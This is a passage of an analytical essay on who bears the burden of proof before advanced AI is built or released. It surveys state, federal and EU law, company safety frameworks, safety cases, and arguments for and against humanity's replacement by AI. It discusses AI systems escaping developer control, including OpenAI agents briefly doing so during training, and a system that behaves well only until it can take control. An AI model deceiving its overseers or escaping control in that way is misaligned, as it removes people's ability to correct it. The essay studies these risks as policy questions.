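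The worry about power is most serious when someone proposes a worldwide ban. Bostrom warns that a government might need a strong control apparatus to enforce a pause, which could push the future in a totalitarian direction. If such a regime lasted forever, people would lose control of their own affairs even though no AI had taken it from them. That loss is comparable to replacement and should be weighed against the risk of it. An ordinary mistaken refusal isn't a loss on that scale, because a court, a new government or the same official can reverse it next year.

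### If a rival would build it anyway

Even a trustworthy regulator can stop only the developers within its reach. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, Liccardo writes that no amount of regulation will stop AI development, and that slowing it "will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century". He is a Democratic member of Congress, so opponents of government are not the only people who make this argument.

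Waiting gives a rival an advantage if a country's fear is that the rival will sell more chatbots, but if its fear is extinction, a second hurried project may only add to the danger. Suppose each country's hurried system has an independent 10 percent chance of killing everyone. If China hurries and the United States doesn't, the risk is 10 percent. If both hurry, it is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. To justify joining the race, Americans would have to show that finishing first would prevent the Chinese system from causing a disaster, or that Chinese dominance would be bad enough to justify nearly doubling the risk of extinction.

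Both countries would be safer if both slowed down. If taking more time cut each system's risk to 3 percent, the combined risk would be about 6 percent. But each government may fear that the other will cheat, so it needs a way to check. Bostrom suggests that if the two countries are nearly tied, they could both suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centers are idle. If a rival will not stop on its own, that is therefore as much a reason to seek an agreement as to race.

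Bostrom warns that an agreement to pause could fail if a country moved its work into a secret program, and that faster chips and better methods could accumulate during a pause and cause a more dangerous jump in capability afterwards. These are good reasons to prefer a short, verifiable pause. But the claim that China would never agree needs evidence, since China has as much to lose from extinction as the United States.

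Some people also doubt that a lead would make anyone safer. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby suggests that a somewhat stronger China might be stabilizing, since the United States dropped atomic bombs when no other country had them. The comparison is reassuring about deliberate attacks, which a government can deter by threatening to retaliate, but less so about an AI system that escapes its makers' control, because nobody knows whether such a system would fear retaliation.

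A race is also a weak argument for leaving companies alone. The United States feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, so it built one through a secret government project that strictly controlled materials and staff. Someone who believes AI is a race for national survival has as much reason to put the government in charge as to let anyone build what they like.

### Which arguments reach replacement

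The studies of drugs and electricity support allowing most technology by default. When a rule turns out too strict or too lax, people can compare the results and change it. Even so, Congress still requires prior approval for new drugs, presumably because a dangerous drug can kill many people before anyone notices. For AI, these studies justify letting people sell translation software or a tutoring program without asking permission first.

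Jones and Bostrom address replacement directly, at least in the form of extinction. They give a good reason not to treat waiting as harmless, and to prefer a short pause that makes people safer to a permanent ban. But the acceptable risk in their models ranges from about 1 percent to 97 percent, depending on assumptions that nobody has confirmed, and a company that favors the higher numbers has no authority to choose them for everyone else. The fear that power will be abused also applies to replacement, but it supports limits on both the regulator and the companies. The race argument mainly supports cooperating with rivals.

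One could still defend the default for advanced AI by denying that replacement could happen too suddenly for people to respond. Dean Ball, who wrote the first draft of the Trump administration's AI policy agenda, makes this argument in *2023* (Ball, 2026). He thinks technology has been overwhelmingly good for people on average, and rejects the idea that an AI system could change the world at once merely by existing, before anyone could influence the result. If he is right, people will have time to correct their mistakes, and much of the ordinary case for permissionless innovation applies to AI. But he is predicting what AI systems will be able to do, and someone still has to bear the burden of proving that prediction.

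## How laws and AI companies assign the burden today

In the United States, a company does not have to prove Ball's prediction to anyone before it releases an AI model. But some laws require companies or governments to show certain things. For each law, we can ask who has to show what, to whom, how convincingly, and what happens if they fail. If a law requires a document but accepts it however weak it is, whoever submits it doesn't have to prove anything.

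### Laws that make governments justify restrictions

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computers, software or algorithms for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". An American business that challenges an ordinary economic regulation normally has to show that the regulation has no rational basis, and it almost always loses. The Act instead places the burden on the government. If a Montana city limited how many processors anyone could run in one building, it would have to show that the limit served a vital public interest and that no milder rule would work. A noise limit would be easier to defend, because the Act lists nuisances from data centers among the compelling interests, along with fraud and harmful deepfakes.

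The wording resembles strict scrutiny, the test American courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Uncertain evidence usually fails this test. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to minors by citing studies that linked the games to aggression. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because the studies didn't show that the games caused aggression, and because the state bore the risk of uncertainty.

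A state that restricted AI training because the median expert sees a 3 percent chance of extinction would probably face the same difficulty. The Act's list of interests is open-ended, so the state could argue that no interest is more compelling than survival. But it would still have to show that the restriction was "demonstrably necessary" when experts disagree about whether the danger exists. Courts have sometimes accepted less proof when national security was at stake. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful methods to terrorist groups without proof that such teaching had led to attacks, but it relied on the federal government's knowledge of foreign affairs, which a state could not claim.

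The Act gives developers limited protection. It binds only state and local governments in Montana, so Congress can still regulate AI there, and a later state legislature can repeal it. In Hohfeld's terms, developers have something like an immunity against cities and agencies but not against the legislature, unless courts agree with the Act's finding that the state constitution already contains this right. Because the Act protects use "for lawful purposes", a legislature that criminalized training a certain kind of system could argue that the Act no longer applied.

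Advocates have credited the Act with a safety rule it does not contain. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, wrote that companies must create "a shutdown mechanism" so that people can take back control, and must review their risks every year. An earlier draft of the bill did include a shutdown duty for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, but Montana legislators removed it before passing the bill. The rule now in force, in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only that whoever deploys such a system write a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system". The Act sets no deadline for the policy, assigns nobody to review it, and provides no penalty for failing to write one.

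Similar bills have stalled in New Hampshire and South Carolina. New Hampshire's House passed one by voice vote in March 2026, after a committee backed it 15 to 0. According to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026), the Senate sent it to "interim study" in May. In practice, this ended its progress for the session. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) lists no action on that state's bill after its referral to a committee in January 2026.

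Ohio's bill would have applied to AI companies more directly than Montana's law. As introduced, it covered the "development" and "deployment" of computing resources as well as their use and possession, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, the legislature's research staff. A committee approved it, but the latest status in the Ohio House's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* shows no vote by the full House. In November the committee's chair said none of the AI bills still before him was ready for a vote, and legislators had only until mid-December to pass anything, as reported in News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*.

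In *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire*, Morabito supported the state's right-to-compute bill on behalf of the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators. He said the bill "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government" and that agencies would have to focus on "tangible, proven threats". Reason Foundation argued in *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) that innovators hurt by burdensome rules would also have a way to seek redress.

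Morabito is right about the burden, but his word "proven" implies a higher standard than the bill's. A restriction can be necessary before a threat has done any harm. But if a court read "demonstrably necessary" as requiring proof of past harm, these laws would burden objectors as much as Thierer's demand for clear evidence of actual harm does.

### A voluntary review that people call licensing

Federal review of new AI models is voluntary for companies. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework by early August. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to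 other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

On paper, the framework gives nobody a burden of proof. Developers may decline to take part. Those that take part let officials test their models, but the order doesn't require developers to show that the models are safe or officials to approve them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could miss dangers if major developers stayed out, if it covered too few models, or if 30 days were too short.

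People came to call this licensing partly because they could not read the rules. On August 3 an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had shown it in advance to selected technology companies but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organizations from the left and the right then asked the White House to publish it.

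It was still unpublished on October 13, when the legal publication Lawfare ran an article by Adam Conner whose headline called it a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who may see it, and whether participating developers may also share their models with foreign governments.

The label also makes sense because officials can hurt a company that stays out. The Commerce Department had made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models in the same month as the order, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. After seeing such an action, companies may feel pressure to take part even though they are formally free to decline.

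Still, a license would be clearer. Someone who applies for a driver's license knows what the test requires and learns whether she has passed, but an AI developer outside the preview cannot find out what would satisfy the officials. The public cannot tell whether the officials have ever objected to a model. This arrangement is bad for companies. It also offers little protection against replacement, because the government selects models by their hacking ability and might never review one that could escape human control by other means, such as persuading people to help it.

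### Laws that make developers explain themselves

California, New York and Illinois have placed a modest burden on developers. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 calculations, which only very large training runs exceed. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

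Under the California law, a catastrophic risk can include a model evading its developer's control, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This covers extinction through loss of control, but probably not a gradual handover, which might never involve an incident that anyone could report.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law, because it would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. State lawyers could have tried to stop a release before anyone was hurt, but they would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill, and the final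 law mostly follows California's disclosure approach.

Illinois added a requirement that the largest developers pay for an independent audit every year. Its Senate Bill 315 also makes them publish a framework and report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first offense and $3 million for later ones. According to a Capitol News Illinois report carried by WTOP, the House passed the bill unanimously, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. It takes effect in January 2028.

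TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits because private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocate who helped to shape the bill, had nearly the opposite complaint. He observed that an auditor only checks whether a company has complied with its own framework, which might itself permit something dangerous. A ferry company whose safety plan called for one life jacket for every two passengers could pass such an audit every year by carrying that many.

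Wisor's complaint is more serious than TechNet's. If a company's written plan is specific, an auditor checking the company against it needs less discretion than TechNet feared. But if the plan is weak, even a perfect audit shows only that the company is following it. Wisor wants outsiders to judge the risks themselves and decide when a model is ready for release. They would need a standard for how much risk is too much, and none of the three state laws sets one.

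The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is capable enough to create "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to things like public health or security. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of learning that a model has reached this threshold or will reach it. A developer that thinks its model is an exception must submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments", and if the Commission finds them unconvincing, the model stays under the stricter rules. Inconclusive evidence counts against the developer, so the developer bears the burden of proof, but only for an exemption from extra duties and not for permission to release the model.

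The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers must show that they comply, either by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission or in some other adequate way. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out in 2025.

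The code comes closest to requiring developers to prove safety before they proceed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes a draft that would have made developers state the conditions under which work on a model "will not proceed" because they had not reduced its risks enough. Companies that sign the final version promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks, including loss of control, acceptable. But each company defines what level of risk is acceptable, so the code has some of the weakness that Wisor found in the Illinois audits. The main difference is that the Commission can examine and dispute the company's reasoning.

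In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

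Congress could change all this in 2027, because Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but expects that the states may move faster. Londono points out that any bill must also survive a veto by a president who wants light regulation. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need as many as 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

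### Who can stop a model before it does harm?

The table shows the burden under each rule. The last row covers the companies' own frameworks, which the state laws require them to publish.

| Rule | Who must show what, and to whom | Standard | What happens if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | State or local officials must justify a restriction, in practice to a court | "Demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" | The court can refuse to enforce the restriction |
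| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody has to show anything; developers may let federal officials test a model | Unpublished as of mid-October 2026 | The order sets no penalty, but officials have other powers |
| California's SB 53 | Developers must show the state and the public that they have a safety framework and follow it | The developer's own framework | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as in California | The developer's own framework | A fine |
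| Illinois's SB 315 (from 2028) | Much the same, with an outside auditor every year | The developer's own framework | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Developers must show the Commission that they have assessed and reduced systemic risks | The Act's duties, usually as the code of practice interprets them | A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can demand that a developer withdraw the model |
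| White House Accord | Companies agree to outside audits | The companies' own controls | No legal penalty |
| Companies' own frameworks | Developers must show, mainly to themselves, that a model is safe enough | Limits that the developer chose | Whatever the developer decides |

Of these rules, only the EU AI Act gives officials an explicit power to keep a model off the market because of what it might do. If an evaluation gives the Commission "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has to make the case, but it can do so before anyone has suffered harm, which would be too soon under Thierer's strictest wording.

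Even the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. So the Commission would have little authority to prevent a model from escaping its developer's control during training, as OpenAI's agents briefly did in September. The code of practice covers development too, but only for companies that chose to sign it.

The state laws rely on fines that are small for the companies they cover. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue that broke the Illinois law a second time could be fined $3 million, or 0.015 percent of its revenue. Under the EU Act, it could be fined 3 percent, or $600 million. Neither fine would deter a company that expected to earn far more by going ahead, and a fine for failing to follow a framework doesn't prevent a dangerous release that the framework allows.

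American officials can still stop a model, as the Commerce Department showed in June when it used export controls, which Congress designed to keep goods and technology out of foreign hands. No AI-specific rule required the department to explain publicly what harm it expected or how likely that harm was. Federal policy therefore formally favors innovators but lets officials act without proving much.

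### Burdens that companies set for themselves

AI companies have borrowed the idea of a safety case from other dangerous industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made offshore operators write a safety case for every installation and submit it to a regulator. The burden of proof is on the operator, which may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted its case.

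In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues described four arguments a developer could make that an advanced AI system is safe. The developer could argue that the system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, or that its controls would prevent one even if the system tried. If the system is too capable for either argument, the developer could argue that it would behave well anyway. The fourth argument relies on the judgment of other AI systems that people have good reason to trust.

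Developers can test the first argument fairly directly, for example by asking a model to attempt tasks it would need to perform to escape. But they can no longer make that argument once systems improve enough, and the remaining arguments are harder to check. A system might behave well only until it could take control, so the evidence for the third argument could look strongest when it is most misleading.

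A safety case also does little good if nobody seriously tries to refute it. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but the case had missed a serious fire hazard that had been on the aircraft for years. An official inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had done the work badly, partly because they assumed an aircraft with 30 years of successful flights must be safe. An AI developer that has already decided to release a model, and whose earlier models did no great harm, could easily make the same mistake.

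Most AI companies have promised something weaker than a safety case that a regulator must accept. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them committed to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" unless sufficiently reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended that a wide range of people help set the thresholds and that these include a margin of safety because risk estimates are so uncertain. They wanted "good, not perfect" thresholds that would prevent harm rather than respond to it.

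They also criticized companies for defining thresholds by a model's most dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. They expected the most likely serious harms, such as lost jobs or discrimination, to come from the combined effect of many systems in important roles. The same criticism applies to a gradual handover, in which every system could stay below its developer's threshold.

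AI companies can drop even clear safety commitments. Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that a new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. OpenAI's safety framework has similarly allowed the company, since 2025, to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

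The worry that a less careful rival would build the system anyway gives these changes some support. But if two leading companies both promise to pause only when they are well ahead, neither has to pause while they are close together, even if both believe that the next system could kill everyone. If one pulls ahead, it has to pause only until its lead is no longer significant. The promise therefore has the least effect during a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

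The companies' leaders seem to recognize the problem. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators and coordinate on the speed of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators inside a company can learn things that published reports leave out, but they can impose a burden of proof only if the company must stop when they aren't satisfied.

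In November OpenAI went furthest in describing what developers should have to prove, proposing that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Taken literally, this reverses Thierer's default for the most capable systems, because a developer with inconclusive evidence about its safeguards couldn't proceed. OpenAI also called for limits that change over time on how much smarter than people AI may become, arguing that people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding even if it shared their goals. It wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

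OpenAI suggested using a quantity called perplexity to define the thresholds, together with other tests. A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next word, and perplexity measures how well it predicts real text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p)

Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The values of −log₂ p are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. The model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

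A company would find it hard to dispute its model's perplexity after measuring it, but companies would have to use the same text and units to compare their models. Perplexity is also a poor guide to what a model does with its knowledge. If two models predicted text equally well but one had much more training in carrying out long tasks by itself, that one would probably be more dangerous. OpenAI allows for this by including other tests, which bring back some of the judgment that a single number would avoid.

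For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the required safeguards to concern monitorability, which is how well people can observe what a model is doing and why. It says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If so, developers will find it harder to produce the evidence they need as the danger grows. This is a good reason to set the requirement now, because a company that has already built a system it can't monitor will be under great pressure to decide that monitoring wasn't essential.

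The proposal leaves open who would decide whether a developer had demonstrated enough. OpenAI says that interpreting the standards will require some judgment and that society must settle how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but it names no body that could refuse a developer permission to proceed. It presents the principles as a basis for standards that all developers would share, and does not promise to stop at the first threshold if the others won't agree. OpenAI complains that it makes costly safety decisions, such as its September pause, without knowing whether other companies hold themselves to comparable standards.

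A company that sets its own standard, judges whether it has met it and can drop it later has no burden of proof in the ordinary sense. A prosecutor has such a burden because someone else decides whether her evidence is strong enough, and she can't lower the standard after hearing the witnesses. A company's safety policy also differs from an ordinary promise, which only the person who received it can waive. Announcing a policy usually gives nobody a claim to hold the company to it, so the company can abandon the policy without anyone's consent.

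Self-imposed burdens can still change what companies do. OpenAI stopped valuable work in September, and publishing limits makes it easier for employees and journalists to notice when a company crosses them. California can now fine a company that violates its published framework, and in Illinois an auditor will check whether companies follow theirs. But California's law lets a company rewrite a framework it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

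## Whether the default covers the replacement of humanity

OpenAI treats the surrender of human control as a disaster to avoid, even if that means never building superintelligence. Some people think AI ought to take humanity's place. If they are right, people who try to stop replacement are opposing something good, and a developer might not need their permission. But whether replacement would be good, whether it is inevitable, and whether builders may bring it about without asking are separate questions.

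### People who welcome replacement

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked forward to a "postbiological" world in *Mind Children* (1988). He compared intelligent machines to children who would work for us for a time and then seek their own fortunes "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He thought little had to be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. He also thought people had little choice, because societies that refused the machines would fall behind those that didn't.

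Moravec's comparison of intelligent machines to children does not show that builders may go ahead without asking, because parents may leave their children their own house but not the neighbors' houses.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, took up the theme in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*. He urged people to embrace succession and asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why succession to AI, or to people whom AI has augmented, is inevitable:

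- humanity has no dominant government and no consensus about how to run the world;
- researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works;
- they won't stop at human-level intelligence; and
- over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton also thinks people should be proud of this, and ranks the arrival of designed intelligence with the appearance of stars, planets and life. But he told Patel that some outcomes would be bad, and that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

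This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's politics. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he rejects "centralized control based on fear/safety" and prefers decentralized cooperation. Such cooperation works when anyone who dislikes an arrangement can stay out of it, as a shopkeeper can refuse to use a chatbot. Nobody could stay out of a world that a superintelligent system had taken over. To keep the change voluntary, somebody would need the authority to stop a developer from imposing it.

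Effective accelerationism, an online movement that formed in 2022, comes closer to claiming that builders need not ask permission. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), the physicist Guillaume Verdon, one of its founders, and a pseudonymous co-author disclaimed any "particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They wanted to follow the "will of the universe", meaning a physical tendency toward civilizations that use more and more energy. The movement shares its name with an older accelerationism. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), a critical article, says the British philosopher Nick Land welcomed the prospect of capitalism creating a superintelligence and ending the human species. It also quotes a description of his followers as seeing democratic restraints as obstacles.

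A tendency in physics doesn't determine what anyone may do. Heat tends to spread, but that doesn't entitle anyone to burn down a barn. Many accelerationists also don't expect humanity to be replaced. The investor Marc Andreessen listed the precautionary principle among his enemies in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), but he insisted that people will always be "the masters of technology". He defends the freedom to build partly because he doesn't believe it will lead to replacement, so his manifesto gives no reason to go ahead if it would.

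The most careful argument that replacement would be good is the philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant traits they like, including consciousness, and without human failings such as cruelty and aging. He then argues from our duties to later generations. Most people think it wrong to do future generations great harm for a small gain to ourselves, for example by heating the planet, even though our choice also affects who will be born. Shiller sees no good reason to treat large benefits differently, so he thinks that if we can make the future much better at a comparatively small sacrifice, we should, whoever ends up living in it. He expects artificial beings to make better use of limited land, energy and materials, and concludes that once we can create such beings, we should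 "engineer the extinction of the human race" to free resources for them.

Shiller then says that this doesn't justify forcing the change "against the wishes of currently existing people". He imagines each generation choosing to be smaller than the one before, until the last humans grow old alongside their artificial successors. He wouldn't stop anyone from having children, and he accepts that we may do nothing wrong by carrying on as we are. His own principle also counts against force, because it applies only when living people would lose comparatively little, and eight billion people who wanted humanity to continue would lose a great deal if someone ended it.

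Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, supports replacing humanity only with the "worthy successor" he hopes for, an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly prefer it to humanity as the ruler of the future. Some of the people he interviews want something different. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, his interview with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the successor is a wiser civilization that uses AI.

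Faggella's condition gives him a reason to oppose an untested system, since it might be unworthy. He also seems to know that few people share his hopes. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he held in New York, where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI could remain a tool. According to Vox, Faggella told Carson that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with Carson.

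Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people who want posthumans to take over reject succession by separate AI systems. They expect to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. They could choose this for themselves, but their choice would not be consent from anyone who preferred to remain human.

| | Would replacement be good? | Is it inevitable? | May builders bring it about without asking? |
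|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Yes, as when children succeed their parents | Nearly, because societies compete | He gives no argument for this |
| Sutton | Yes, if it goes well | Yes | No, change should be voluntary |
| Verdon and his co-author | Acceptable, if intelligence spreads | They see a physical tendency toward it | They oppose restraints, but physics gives no permission |
| Shiller | Yes, if the successors live better lives | He doesn't claim so | Not against people's wishes |
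| Faggella | Yes, if the successor is worthy | He doubts that humans can rule forever | His definition leaves this open |

### Why neither claim gives permission

Causing an event can be wrong even if the event is inevitable. Somebody will almost certainly burgle a house in Chicago next week, but no burglar can use that as a defense. Everyone alive will die eventually, but killing them today is still murder. If humanity's replacement is coming, it could still come next year or in five hundred years, with or without the agreement of the people it affects.

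Sutton's argument also depends on the decisions of researchers, who could choose to stop at human-level intelligence. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but many countries forbid cloning people, and nobody has credibly claimed to have done it. This shows that people don't build everything they can, though the same restraint might not last for AI, because superintelligence offers much more money and power than cloning.

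Some builders expect replacement without wanting it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a man at a large AI company who thought superintelligence would permanently disempower humanity. He said this was "not my preferred outcome" but believed people could no longer stop superintelligence. He may be right that his company's rivals would go on without him, but if everyone at every company reasons this way, their belief that nobody can stop helps make it true.

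The claim that replacement would be good does not give permission either. A woman who could replace a shabby street with much better homes for other, happier families still may not evict the people who live there. Governments sometimes take land for a public purpose, but they have to follow a legal procedure and pay the owners, who can then live somewhere else. In Hohfeld's terms, being able to improve the world doesn't give anyone a power over other people's claims.

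A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, might reply that a good enough result justifies replacing humanity. But she can't defend the builder by appealing to a liberty to innovate, because she thinks people may do only what turns out best. She would also have to be right about the result. If the successors turned out not to be conscious, nobody would be left to enjoy the better future. Shiller assumes they would be conscious but calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* lists other traits its author would want in a successor, including separate individuals and an interest in art and philosophy, and notes that some of these would not follow from intelligence alone.

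### Extinction and loss of control as harms

Thierer's freedom to tinker doesn't include harming others, so a defender could argue that the default covers replacement because replacement isn't a harm. By Feinberg's test, replacement is a harm if it sets back people's interests and wrongs them.

An AI system that killed everyone would clearly harm people. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because we are no longer there to suffer it, but by that reasoning murder wouldn't harm its victims either. The harm would remain even if the surviving AI systems were happy, just as a burglar still robs his victim if he gives the money to a needier family.

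Suppose the system takes permanent control, but everyone stays alive and becomes healthier and richer. Imagine a man who tricks a court into making him the legal guardian of a competent woman. Even if he invests her savings well and finds her a better doctor and a nicer apartment, he has wronged her, because she had an interest in running her own life and he took that from her. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people with a kindly master are still unfree, because they depend on his staying kind. The woman could go back to court, but people under the permanent rule of an AI system would have no such recourse.

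Sutton doubts that people have much control to lose. His interview with Faggella is titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, and he told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons or national governments. He is right about most individuals, but people acting together have a good deal of control. Crowds opened the Berlin Wall in 1989, which no single protester could have done. Rulers are limited by their need for soldiers, workers and taxpayers, and by the fact that they eventually die. A system that needed nobody's work and never died would not have these limits.

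Permanent loss of control is a harm, even if it makes people richer. If Thierer's default excluded this harm as "intangible", it would also permit a developer to put everyone under guardianship, as long as the developer managed their affairs well.

### A slow handover in which nobody dies early

Suppose that over several centuries, AI systems take on more and more work and decisions. People come to prefer artificial companions and have fewer children. Nobody kills or forces anyone, and the last human dies comfortably at 110. It is hard to name a victim, because the last humans may have had good lives and the people who were never born don't exist to be worse off.

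Philosophers call the difficulty with such cases the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Almost any large decision affects who will exist. If a country builds a railway, people meet different partners and have different children. Suppose the railway also leaves poison in the soil that makes some of their great-grandchildren ill. They can't say that the railway made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. If an act harms only those it makes worse off, building the railway doesn't seem to have harmed them.

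Advocates of succession can't rely on the claim that people who never exist lose nothing. If it is true, artificial beings who never exist lose nothing either, and we would do them no wrong by not creating them. Shiller understands this, so his principle counts the quality of future lives, whoever lives them. But then the human lives that replacement prevents also count, and he has to show that the artificial lives would be better.

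The search for a victim also overlooks what living people lose. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked how we would feel if we knew humanity would die out soon after our own natural deaths. He thought many activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would lose their point. We care about what happens after us, even though we won't be there to see it. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher accepts that this "collective afterlife" matters but argues that artificial offspring could provide it. They might do so for someone who regards the machines as heirs, but perhaps not for a woman who hopes her grandchildren's grandchildren will sing her mother's songs.

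People born during the handover could also have a complaint. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree to have a child and sell it to a rich man as a slave. They would not otherwise have had the child, and its life as a slave may still be worth living. So they haven't made the child worse off, but they have wronged it. By the same reasoning, a generation that permanently gave its power to AI systems could wrong its children by having them when they could never govern themselves, even if the children were glad to exist.

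It also matters how the population declines. *Why I am not a successionist* presents a thought experiment in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. Most of us would say that the llamas have wronged the chimps, even though they kill nobody.

Voluntary childlessness is different because people are free to decide not to have children. It is also slow. If women worldwide had 0.75 children each, about South Korea's recent rate, each generation would be a little more than a third the size of the last, and eight billion people would take about 22 generations, or roughly 650 years, to die out. People could choose to have more children at almost any point, as long as they still ran their own affairs. So in a slow handover, the point of no return is the loss of control, which could come long before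 the population became dangerously small.

### Intending replacement and foreseeing it

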